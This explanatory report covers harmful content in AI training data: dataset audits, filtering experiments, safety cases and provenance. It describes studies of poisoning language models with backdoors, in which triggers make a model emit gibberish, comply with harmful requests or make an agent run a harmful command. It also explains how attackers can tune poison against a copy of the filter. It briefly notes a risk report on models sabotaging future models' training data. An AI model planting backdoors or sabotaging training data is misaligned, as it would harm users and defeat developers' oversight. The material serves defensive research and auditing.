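Other companies have disclosed less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible abuse material in training data, while Anthropic said it had reported none. Outsiders don't know how many images each company scanned or which lists it checked them against, so they can't tell whether a low count reflects a clean dataset or a weak search. In January 2026, an NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as "a handful". In March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counted more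 than 12,000 reports about training data, excluding Amazon's. These reports are also flags, since NCMEC is relying on what the companies indicated.

For text, Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages each from FineWeb, unfiltered Common Crawl and C4 (an older filtered corpus). It labelled 3.9% of the FineWeb pages toxic. The table gives the share of pages it labelled toxic in each source. A page can belong to more than one category.

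| Kind of toxic content | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Any | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Sexual content is much rarer in the filtered corpora, but FineWeb's overall share of toxic pages is almost the same as the raw crawl's. The number of toxic pages can fall sharply without changing their share, because quality filters also discard huge numbers of harmless pages, such as shopping pages.

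With samples this large, sampling error is only about 0.04 percentage points, and errors in the labels add much more uncertainty. On 491 pages that experts had also labelled, the model's precision was 0.87 and its recall 0.79. About a third of those pages were toxic, which implies that the model wrongly flagged around 6% of the others. At that rate, it would flag more than 3.9% of FineWeb's pages even if none were toxic.

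The false-positive rate on ordinary pages must therefore be lower, which is plausible because an earlier prompt had flagged most of the test pages as possibly harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with a recall of 79%, gives the following results for FineWeb.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share of toxic pages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 3% | 1.2% |

Mendu and colleagues' 3.9% is best read as the share of pages that one model flags under one definition. The self-harm figures are especially doubtful because the model's precision for that category was 0.59 on a test set with only 12 self-harm pages.

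### Comparing the figures

| Dataset | Items counted | Number | Per million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Confirmed abuse images | 1,008 | 0.17 | Floor |
| LAION-5B | Links matching hash lists | 2,236 | 0.38 | Flags |
| NudeNet | Known or suspected abusive images | Nearly 680 | About 970 | Mostly a floor |
| CommonPool | Résumés matched to a public profile | 136,000–200,000 | 11–16 | Estimate |
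| CommonPool | Images with unblurred faces | 100–119 million | 7,800–9,300 | Estimate |
| Amazon's web data | Hash matches, since removed | 1,098,047 | Unknown | Flags |
| Amazon's web data | Confirmed abuse items, since removed | 4,376 | Unknown | Floor before filtering |
| FineWeb | Pages labelled toxic | 39,000 in a sample of a million | 39,000 | Flags in a sample |

These minimum rates are hard to compare because they depend on how thoroughly people searched. NudeNet's rate is more than 5,000 times LAION-5B's confirmed rate. Much of that gap is probably real, since NudeNet consists of images chosen for nudity, but the charity also had a far smaller collection to search. Amazon confirmed over four times as many abuse items as Thiel did, but it has not said exactly how many items it scanned, so we can't tell whose data had the higher rate.

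The two CommonPool estimates are comparable, and a later audit using the same definitions and search could show whether a new version was cleaner. LAION-5B's count, however, could double with a new hash list even if the dataset did not change.

### What outsiders can't check

Thiel's audit depended on material that LAION had published with the links, including safety scores, image fingerprints and data for finding similar images. Thiel told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because the dataset was open. The open data also allowed LAION to repeat the search with longer lists, and allows anyone to question its conclusions.

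*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for finding problematic content in FineWeb, a public text corpus. *Safety Pretraining* used a similar tool to count harmful phrases in its own training data. A phrase match only flags a page as possibly harmful, because a page that condemns a slur may contain the same words as one that uses it.

LAION deleted tens of millions of other links along with those to suspected abuse images, so that nobody could get a list of the abuse images by comparing the old and new versions. Links in open datasets go dead, so an auditor sees less than the first developers did. In CommonPool, 19% of the failed downloads happened because websites refused access, and those images may still exist in copies that developers made earlier.

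When a dataset is closed, outsiders have only what the company tells them. An NCMEC contact told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's 2025 reports did not include the matching file or even its hash. NCMEC learned of the false positives about a week before the Bloomberg story appeared.

The audited datasets are also an unusual group, because somebody chose to release them. Closed datasets could be cleaner, since large companies can afford hash matching and human review, or dirtier, since their makers don't expect outsiders to search them. Even among public datasets, auditors don't choose at random. Thiel's project began after someone reported finding problematic content in LAION-5B and being unable to get anyone to act on it. Averaging the rates from these audits would therefore give a poor estimate for a closed dataset.

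The findings about sources and methods are easier to apply to other datasets. LAION-5B, CommonPool, C4 and FineWeb all come from Common Crawl, so a company that starts from the same crawl should expect to collect similar material. A company that relies on keywords and a general classifier to remove abuse images is using the kind of filter that missed at least 1,008 of them in LAION-5B.

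## Training experiments with known amounts of harmful or poisoned text

To find out whether a model will learn anything dangerous from harmful documents left in its training data, researchers train models on data with a known amount of unwanted text left in. A developer can't work this out just from knowing that, say, about 20,000 harmful documents remain. Small models learn too little about weapons for such tests to show much, so most experiments use a harmless stand-in such as Spanish or medicine. To study poisoning, researchers add a known number of poisoned documents to otherwise clean data.

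### Small amounts of missed text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to train a model that knew English but no Spanish. They used a language model to translate 466 million tokens of English children's stories into 718 million tokens of Spanish. They trained models with 64 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and varied the share of the Spanish text that a simulated filter had missed. They measured how much Spanish each model had learned by its *loss* on Spanish stories, which is higher when the model predicts them badly.

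With plain filtering, the model's loss on Spanish text dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. It dropped more slowly with *selective gradient masking*, which trains on all the text but reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Stories labelled as Spanish change only that part, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories also tend to change mainly that part, so deleting it removes much of what the model learned from them.

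To measure what stays behind, Shilov and colleagues define *leakage* by comparison with ordinary training:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (Spanish tokens that the filter missed)

When the filter missed 20% of the Spanish text, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. It predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the two, was 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Plain filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns from the missed text in the ordinary way. That figure therefore doesn't measure how much damage the missed text does.

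Even low miss rates left a lot of Spanish in this experiment because Spanish made up 61% of the tokens before filtering. Missing 1% of it left 7.2 million tokens, or 1.5% of the kept text. In the running example, harmful documents are 0.002% of the kept set, a share about 750 times smaller. The quick drop in loss is a warning about filters that miss a little of a very common subject, and it may not apply to rare subjects.

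A second experiment used Wikipedia, where biology makes up only 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters and compared two filters. One removed only articles labelled as biology, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain some biology. An unfiltered model would have needed about 5% as much computing power to match the first model on biology, and about 4% to match the second. Removing the neighbouring subjects suppressed biology only slightly more, but it made the model much worse at those subjects.

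Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much larger effect from leftover text. They removed medical text from educational web pages, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding individual medical tokens. After document filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with a thirtieth of the compute. After token filtering, they matched unfiltered models trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

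Much of the gap probably comes from medical passages in documents about something else. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18%. At least 59% of all documents therefore passed with some medical text in them, and a developer who counts bad documents would not count any of these.

Rathi and Radford also measured the effect of wrong labels directly. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped each of its decisions with probability *r*, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, which gives

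error rate = 0.11 + 0.78*r*

Flipping 10% of the filtering decisions, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. A series of models with up to 521 million parameters was trained for each error rate. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases reduced its effectiveness by smaller and smaller amounts.

This experiment has no results for error rates below 11%, the range a developer with a very good filter would aim for. Random flips also spread the missed tokens evenly across medicine. Real filters tend to miss particular topics or styles, so from the same number of missed tokens a model might learn a lot about one disease and very little about the rest of medicine.

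In another test, Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of training, so the model saw all the medical text up to that point. This made filtering about ten times less effective by the same compute comparison. They also found that lowering the threshold, which removes more text, can make up for a poor classifier, because a large enough model can still learn other subjects from the text that remains.

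### Stricter and looser filters on a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues trained much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They tested them on biology relevant to weapons, a subject closer to the real concern. The stricter filters removed every document that the word list flagged, while the looser ones used the classifier to restore some of them.

The table shows accuracy on two versions of the test. In one, the model saw four options, and the researchers had excluded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing gives 25% on both.

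| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the last phase | Options shown | Answers rated separately | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% |

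All four filters had a clear effect, but the differences between them are too small to interpret. The tests have 868 and 1,076 questions, so each average has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the four averages span only 1.1 points. The strictest filter was not the best when the model was given the options. When the model rated answers separately, all four scores were close to chance, so that test could not have shown an advantage for the stricter filters.

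The comparison also doesn't test the effect of the documents that matter most for estimating what remains. All four filters started with the same word list, so dangerous documents without the listed terms were available to all four models. The filters differed only in how they handled documents the list had caught. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with a much looser classifier threshold, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase. Its scores would show more about the effect of leftover text, but the published comparison doesn't include them.

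Another of their experiments roughly indicates how much text it takes to teach a model this subject. They trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material. Those tokens amount to 0.055% of the original training total, nearly 30 times the share of harmful text in the running example. Scattered harmful text that the filter missed might therefore teach a model of this size very little, though text seen throughout training could have a different effect from text concentrated at the end.

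### How much harmful text is tolerable

None of these experiments gives a residual rate that is safe in general. Their results probably differ partly because they cover different subjects. Almost any Spanish story helps a model predict other Spanish stories, so every missed document does some damage. But a model may be able to answer a question about a particular laboratory method only if it has seen one of the few documents that describe it. A thousand leftover virology papers might then not affect the score, even though a single leftover set of instructions could be what the developer was worried about.

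The studies also seem to disagree about larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because they can learn from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. However, they measured effectiveness relative to unfiltered models, and their filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A residual rate that was harmless in one model might therefore be too high for a larger one.

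It also matters whether a model's learning depends on the share of harmful text or the amount. If the 20,000 harmful documents in the running example average 1,000 tokens, they contain 20 million tokens. This is a tiny share of the training data, but nearly three times the 7.2 million Spanish tokens left by a 1% miss rate in the experiment with children's stories. None of the three studies varied the share and the amount separately, so they don't show which one learning depends on.

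For some kinds of harmful text, the best amount to leave in the training data may not be zero. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies, including *Safety Pretraining*, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from certain documents, and less well against general tendencies such as rudeness, which it can learn in many ways.

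### A fixed number of poisoned documents

There is direct evidence that the effect of poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular *trigger*. Their poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

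The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each combination of model size and data amount, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models in total.

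The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor was about equally strong in all the models, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The same pattern appeared in other settings. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, Souly and colleagues added poisoned examples when fine-tuning a finished chat model, so that it would comply with harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

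A residual rate is therefore a poor measure of safety from poisoning. If a developer doubles the corpus and the rate stays at one poisoned document in four million, the number of poisoned documents doubles from about 250 to 500. An attacker who has placed 250 documents does not need to add more when the corpus grows, even though the rate falls.

The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, while the kept set in the running example would contain nearly a trillion at 1,000 tokens per document. The figure of 250 documents is a useful benchmark for audits, but other behaviours or much larger models could need more or fewer.

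### More harmful behaviours and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and poisoned only the pretraining data to plant a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command. The backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data.

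The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command after all this training. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger is ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A trigger made of ordinary text is particularly worrying because it can appear in a user's normal work without any action by the attacker. The most effective poison was also ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues point out that it has no special format that a filter could look for.

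A poison share of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues used. The largest model still ran the harmful command some of the time when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of these lower doses, so the result is less certain. They also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment can't show whether a fixed number of documents would still be enough to poison a model as the corpus grows.

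Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports the opposite trend after fine-tuning. Its poison made models prefer one of two named entities, such as products or organisations. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised the preference from 55.3% to 73.9%. Fine-tuning removed about 60% of this effect in that model and more than 85% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This may be because a changed preference affects many ordinary answers, so clean training can correct it. A backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, and clean training data rarely includes the trigger.

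The share of bad text still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without planting a backdoor and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share, the damage was roughly

damage = *C* × *ε*^*a*

The constants *C* and *a* changed with model size and training time. In a simple mathematical model of learning, *a* would be 2, so removing 90% of the poison would remove 99% of the damage. The fitted values of *a* were not whole numbers, and the paper shows that *a* can be below 1 in a model where rare examples carry much of the information. With an *a* of 0.5, removing 90% of the poison would still leave 32% of the damage. The formula does not cover backdoors, which can work perfectly while the model's general quality stays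 the same.

### Finding 250 poisoned documents by sampling

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are in the kept set of 989 million. If reviewers read a random fraction *f* of the documents, each poisoned one has a probability of 1 − *f* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all 250 stay out is about (1 − *f*)^250. Setting this to 5% gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

Reviewers would have to read about 11.8 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. At one minute per document, this would take one person about 110 years of full-time work. The sample would contain about three poisoned documents on average, and the reviewers would have to recognise one on sight.

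Recognising poison may be harder than finding it. If a reviewer recognises a poisoned document with probability *s*, the required fraction is about 1.2%/*s*.

| Chance of recognising a poisoned document | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.8 million |
| 50% | 23.6 million |
| 10% | 118 million |
| 1% | More than the whole kept set |

In the last row, even reading all 989 million documents would give only a 92% chance of recognising one.

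A language model could read 11.8 million documents quickly, but false alarms would then be the main problem. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 11,800 harmless documents along with the three poisoned ones. Better sampling could reduce the number of documents to read, but a limit that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved implies that any audit able to rule out 250 poisoned documents, wherever they are, would have to read at least 3.6 million on average.

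Repetition could make poisoned pages even harder to find by sampling. If the training mix repeats its top-tier pages seven times, and repeats teach a model as much as new documents, an attacker would need only 36 poisoned pages in that tier. Reviewers would have to read about 79 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

Sampling is much better at detecting heavy poisoning than light poisoning. When poison makes up 0.1% of the data, as in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, a random sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, provided these are about as long as the others. At their lowest dose, the same chance would require a sample of about 600,000 documents. A moderate audit that finds no poison can therefore make a large-scale attack unlikely, as long as the reviewers can recognise the poison.

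### Attackers who adapt to the filter

If a filter catches 98% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to place about 12,500 in the crawl for 250 to get through, unless the attacker first tests them on a copy of the filter. An attacker who does this can write 12,500 drafts and publish only the 250 that pass, so the filter's recall on the published poison is zero.

The developer's test with planted documents would still give a recall of 98%, because the filter still catches 98% of documents that nobody chose for their ability to pass it. An estimate of what remains based on that recall would therefore miss the extra 250. Even an attacker without a copy of the filter may get most of their documents through. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 93.6% of a poisoning service's output passed a code filter. At that rate, an attacker would need to publish only about 267 documents to get 250 through.

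Capture-recapture fails in a similar way. In the first example, the overlap between two detectors gave an estimate of 800 documents missed by both. If an attacker then adds 250 documents that pass both detectors, neither detector's list changes, so the estimate stays at 800. A third detector would have the same weakness if the attacker could test against it too.

The attacker cannot influence which documents a random sample includes, but the reviewers may still mistake the poison for harmless text.

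Souly and colleagues point out that developers have one advantage, which is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer examines the data and the trained model. A developer can build a new detector after collecting the crawl, or keep one secret, so that no attacker could have tested against it. A detector that caught even half of the 250 documents would almost certainly expose the attack, and the developer could then search for others from the same source. The developer still couldn't use the detector's recall on ordinary documents to estimate its recall on the poisoned ones.

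### Controlling sources and testing the model

Developers don't need to recognise poison to restrict who can add text to the corpus. At present, poison is easy to add. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, at about $60. That attack works because the content behind a link can change after the dataset's makers have looked at it. If the makers publish a hash of each file with its link, developers can reject files that have changed.

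Better records of provenance would also reduce the number of documents reviewers have to read. The 1.2% in the calculation above depends only on the number of poisoned documents. If strangers could have written or edited only 100 million of the 989 million documents, reviewers could sample only from those and read about 1.2 million. This works only if the other sources really are closed, because the audit would miss any poisoned documents an attacker had planted by breaking into one of them.

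Developers can also ask a *red team*, a group that acts as the attacker, to try to get poisoned text through the pipeline. Unlike ordinary planted documents, the red team's texts can be adapted to the filter. If the team submits 500 texts and the filter catches them all, the rule of three implies that at most about 0.6% of such texts would pass. An attacker with the same skill would then have to publish at least about 42,000 for 250 to get through. If the team can revise its texts after each failure, the number of attempts it needs is more informative than the share that pass. Either result depends on the team's time and knowledge, and a real attacker may have more of both.

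Testing the trained model doesn't require finding the poisoned documents, but ordinary tests rarely reveal backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. The poisoned agents never ran the harmful command on a standard set of clean tasks. On other tasks without the trigger, they ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts, or six in 10,000.

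Testers are also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it appears in one of every 100 million ordinary prompts, a test with a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Researchers are developing methods to search for triggers or for signs of a backdoor inside the network. Such a search can prove that a backdoor exists, but if it finds nothing, the method may have been searching for the wrong kind of trigger.

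Further training on clean data may weaken an undetected backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor fade slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The agents' backdoor survived all three later stages of clean training, so a developer cannot assume that routine training will remove a backdoor.

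## Claims about training data in safety cases

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, and can set out its reasoning in a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned, evidence-backed explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write them. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to explain why the evidence justifies concluding that it is safe enough, rather than only list precautions.

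*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "fewer than 100,000 harmful documents remain". *Evidence*, such as a test result or a log, supports a claim directly. An *argument* is an explanation of why evidence or narrower claims establish a broader claim. It may split the broader claim into parts, for example by treating web pages, licensed books and machine-written text separately. It may also substitute something measurable for the thing of interest, such as a sample for all the text kept after filtering. That substitution needs a side-claim, in this case that the sample was random.

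A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. For instance, the reviewers might have overlooked the harmful documents in the sample. Goemans and colleagues recommend writing defeaters into the safety case, so that readers can see how the argument could fail and what needs fixing.

### Five claims about training data

The table lists five claims that a developer might make about its data, roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

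| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a stated filter | Code, settings and logs that account for every file | A skipped file, or a filter that was switched off |
| Every document has a recorded source | An address, a collection date and a hash for each document | Missing or forged records |
| The residual rate is below *x* | A random sample read by reviewers of known accuracy | A biased sample, missed harm or too narrow a definition |
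| The residual count is below *k* | The same, plus the exact size of the kept set | The same, or documents added later |
| No poisoned document is present | Almost nothing available today | One poisoned document |

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, and running a filter is a step in a process. The claim that a filter was run can therefore only support other claims, and it may be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure. Those filters screened conversations, not training data, but a data pipeline could fail in the same way. Anthropic published a risk report in February without considering the platforms its contractors used. It has since changed its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks other problems of this kind are more likely.

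The requirement for a recorded source is easy to meet. Every page in Common Crawl comes with a web address and a date, so the developer in the running example could truthfully claim a recorded source for all 989 million kept documents, including the 20,000 harmful ones.

A rate can be converted into a count and back when the corpus is fixed, but a developer who claims the same rate as last year for a larger corpus is allowing more harmful documents. If the kept set were ten times as large, a claim that fewer than 100,000 harmful documents remain would need a clean sample of nearly 300,000 documents instead of about 30,000.

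Sampling cannot practically rule out all poison. If the kept set contained a single poisoned document, reviewers would have to read 95% of the set, or about 940 million documents, to have a 95% chance of drawing it, and they would also have to recognise it as poisoned. Even supporting a claim that there are fewer than 250 poisoned documents would take a sample of about 11.8 million. A developer could more realistically claim that outsiders had no way to add text to certain sources.

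### A worked example

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 100,000 harmful documents remain. The case rests on five narrower claims:

1. The written definition of "harmful" covers the text that the developer is worried about.
2. The documents that reviewers read are an independent random sample of the kept set.
3. The reviewers recognise at least 90% of harmful documents.
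4. They found no harmful documents in the sample.
5. The model trained on the audited documents and nothing else.

If reviewers never missed anything, a clean sample of about 29,600 documents would be enough. At 90% sensitivity, they would need to read about 33,000, which would take 550 hours at one minute each.

The 90% is itself an estimate. If reviewers recognised 180 of 200 planted documents, their true sensitivity could be as low as 85%. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for the sensitivity estimate and 2.5% for the sample. The number of documents to read is then

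−ln(0.025) × 989 million / (100,000 × 0.85) ≈ 43,000

The true number of harmful documents, 20,000, is far below the limit, but reviewers have only about a 46% chance of finding none of them in a sample of 43,000. A sensible plan would use a larger sample from the start and allow a few harmful documents in it.

The case has several possible defeaters, and the first is the definition of harmful text. In the earlier example with borderline documents, the count was 80,000 if a single reviewer judged each document and 151,400 if an objection from any of three reviewers was enough. The developer's claim would be true under the first rule and false under the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whether text is harmful also depends on its context. The claim therefore has to include the counting rule.

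The planted documents may also have been easier to recognise than the real ones. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful documents, a clean sample of 33,000 supports a limit of about 180,000. Clustering can have a larger effect. If the reviewers read 20 pages from each of 1,650 websites, and pages on the same site have a correlation of 0.3, the limit rises to about 670,000.

Finally, the data may change after the audit. Adding documents can increase the number of harmful ones, though deleting them can't, and developers keep collecting data until shortly before release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for a model released on 3 September. If the developer in the example added 10 million documents after the audit, the audit would put no limit on how many of those were harmful, so the developer would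 have to sample them separately.

### How confidence shrinks

The overall claim is true only if all five narrower claims are true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they might be related, the developer can instead add up each claim's 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75%.

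In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. They expect that level of confidence to be very difficult to reach, especially where the case depends on judgements about the future. A complete safety case would have many more components.

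Raising the sample's confidence level from 95% to 99% means reading about 51,000 documents instead of 33,000, which many developers could afford. But reading more documents won't make the developer more confident that the definition is right or that nobody added files later.

These percentages also mean different things. A 95% statistical bound comes from a method that wrongly clears an over-limit corpus at most 5% of the time, while being 95% confident in a definition is a personal judgement. Multiplying the two gives a rough guide to overall confidence, not a measured probability.

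Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make either a strong claim with lower confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence. For example, a clean sample that supports "fewer than 100,000" at 95% confidence also supports "fewer than 200,000" at 99.75%, because doubling the limit squares the chance of missing everything, from 0.05 to 0.05². The weaker claim may be better if its limit is still acceptable.

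If a developer makes separate claims about ten kinds of harm, each with a bound at 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten bounds hold is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. Raising each bound to 99.5% confidence restores the overall figure to 95%, but reviewers must read about 77% more text. They can check each document for all ten harms at once, so they don't need ten separate samples.

Confidence can also increase when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. Barrett and colleagues stress that their result applies to arguments in which every part has to hold. A developer could combine a random sample with a planted-document test, so that a mistake in one would not necessarily invalidate the other. But both would fail if they used the same faulty definition.

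### From the data to the model's behaviour

A safety case has to reach a conclusion about harm, and a count of harmful documents doesn't establish one on its own. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. To argue from a document count that a model's risk is below such a threshold, the developer would have to show that the model learns too little from the remaining documents to matter and that it can't get the same knowledge in another way.

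In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained without any images that the filter considered unsafe still produced some unsafe ones. When the training images were real instead of synthetic, 23.1% of the outputs were unsafe. The researchers think this happened mainly because the models combined parts of harmless images, not because the filter had missed unsafe ones. Further training on only safe images made unsafe outputs more common for every model. Language models may be less able to combine harmless text into exact laboratory instructions, but the developer would have to test that.

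A model can also receive harmful information after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biological information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information. Filtering is therefore better evidence that a model lacks harmful information than that it can't help someone use it.

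For these reasons, direct tests of the model usually carry more weight. Goemans and colleagues build their safety case on an *inability argument*, which uses such tests to show that the model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. An estimate of the remaining text can strengthen this argument. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge might mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers failed to elicit it. Good evidence that the training data contained very little on the subject makes the first explanation the more likely one.

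### What provenance records add

Provenance records can deal with some of the defeaters in the worked example, especially changes to the data. The basic method is to compute a cryptographic hash for every kept document, then combine these into one short hash for the whole collection. If anyone adds, removes or alters a document, the combined hash changes. The developer can give this hash to an auditor before the auditor draws the sample, and compute it again when training starts. If the two hashes match, the training files are the ones the auditor sampled from.

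Digital signatures help establish where a file came from. A publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that it came from the key's owner and that nobody has changed it since. A custody log records which people and programs handled the file and what they did. If investigators later find a poisoned document, they can use the log to look for others that arrived by the same route.

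The log should cover AI systems as well as people. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. In a risk report reviewed by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic considers eight ways that a model could cause harm through sabotage, including poisoning the training data of future models. According to NDTV, Anthropic also expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". The log should therefore record which model wrote each synthetic document and what instructions it had.

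Researchers have also proposed ways to prove which data a model trained on. The developer saves the training code, the order of the data and regular copies of the unfinished model. An auditor repeats a few stretches of training and checks that each result matches the next saved copy. This could expose a developer who trained on a substantially different corpus. It is less useful for finding small changes, because an auditor who repeats 1% of the training has a 99% chance of missing a change that affects only one stretch.

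Records of where a document came from do not show that it is harmless. A respected publisher can sign a file that contains dangerous instructions, and someone who steals the publisher's key can sign a poisoned one. Wikipedia keeps a full history of who edited each page and when, but an attacker's edit can still be in the copy that a developer downloads. Good records do narrow the search for poison to the sources that strangers could change.

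### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use at least basic filtering as part of their safety work. Few disclose enough for others to judge how well the filtering works. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how it did so, how much it removed or how it judged success.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers of the earliest models did not consider harmful content at all. After researchers drew attention to the problem around 2021, some teams described their filters fully, and the makers of C4 released both filtered and unfiltered versions. More recent reports tend to be vague. Google's Gemma report, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without further detail. The survey lists ten models whose reports did not mention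 any filtering for harm, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

Documents from 2026 are not much more informative. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering, which mentions a data processing pipeline and reducing personal information. OpenAI adds in its public summary for the same model that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. Because of the word "may", this is not even a claim that OpenAI used a particular filter.

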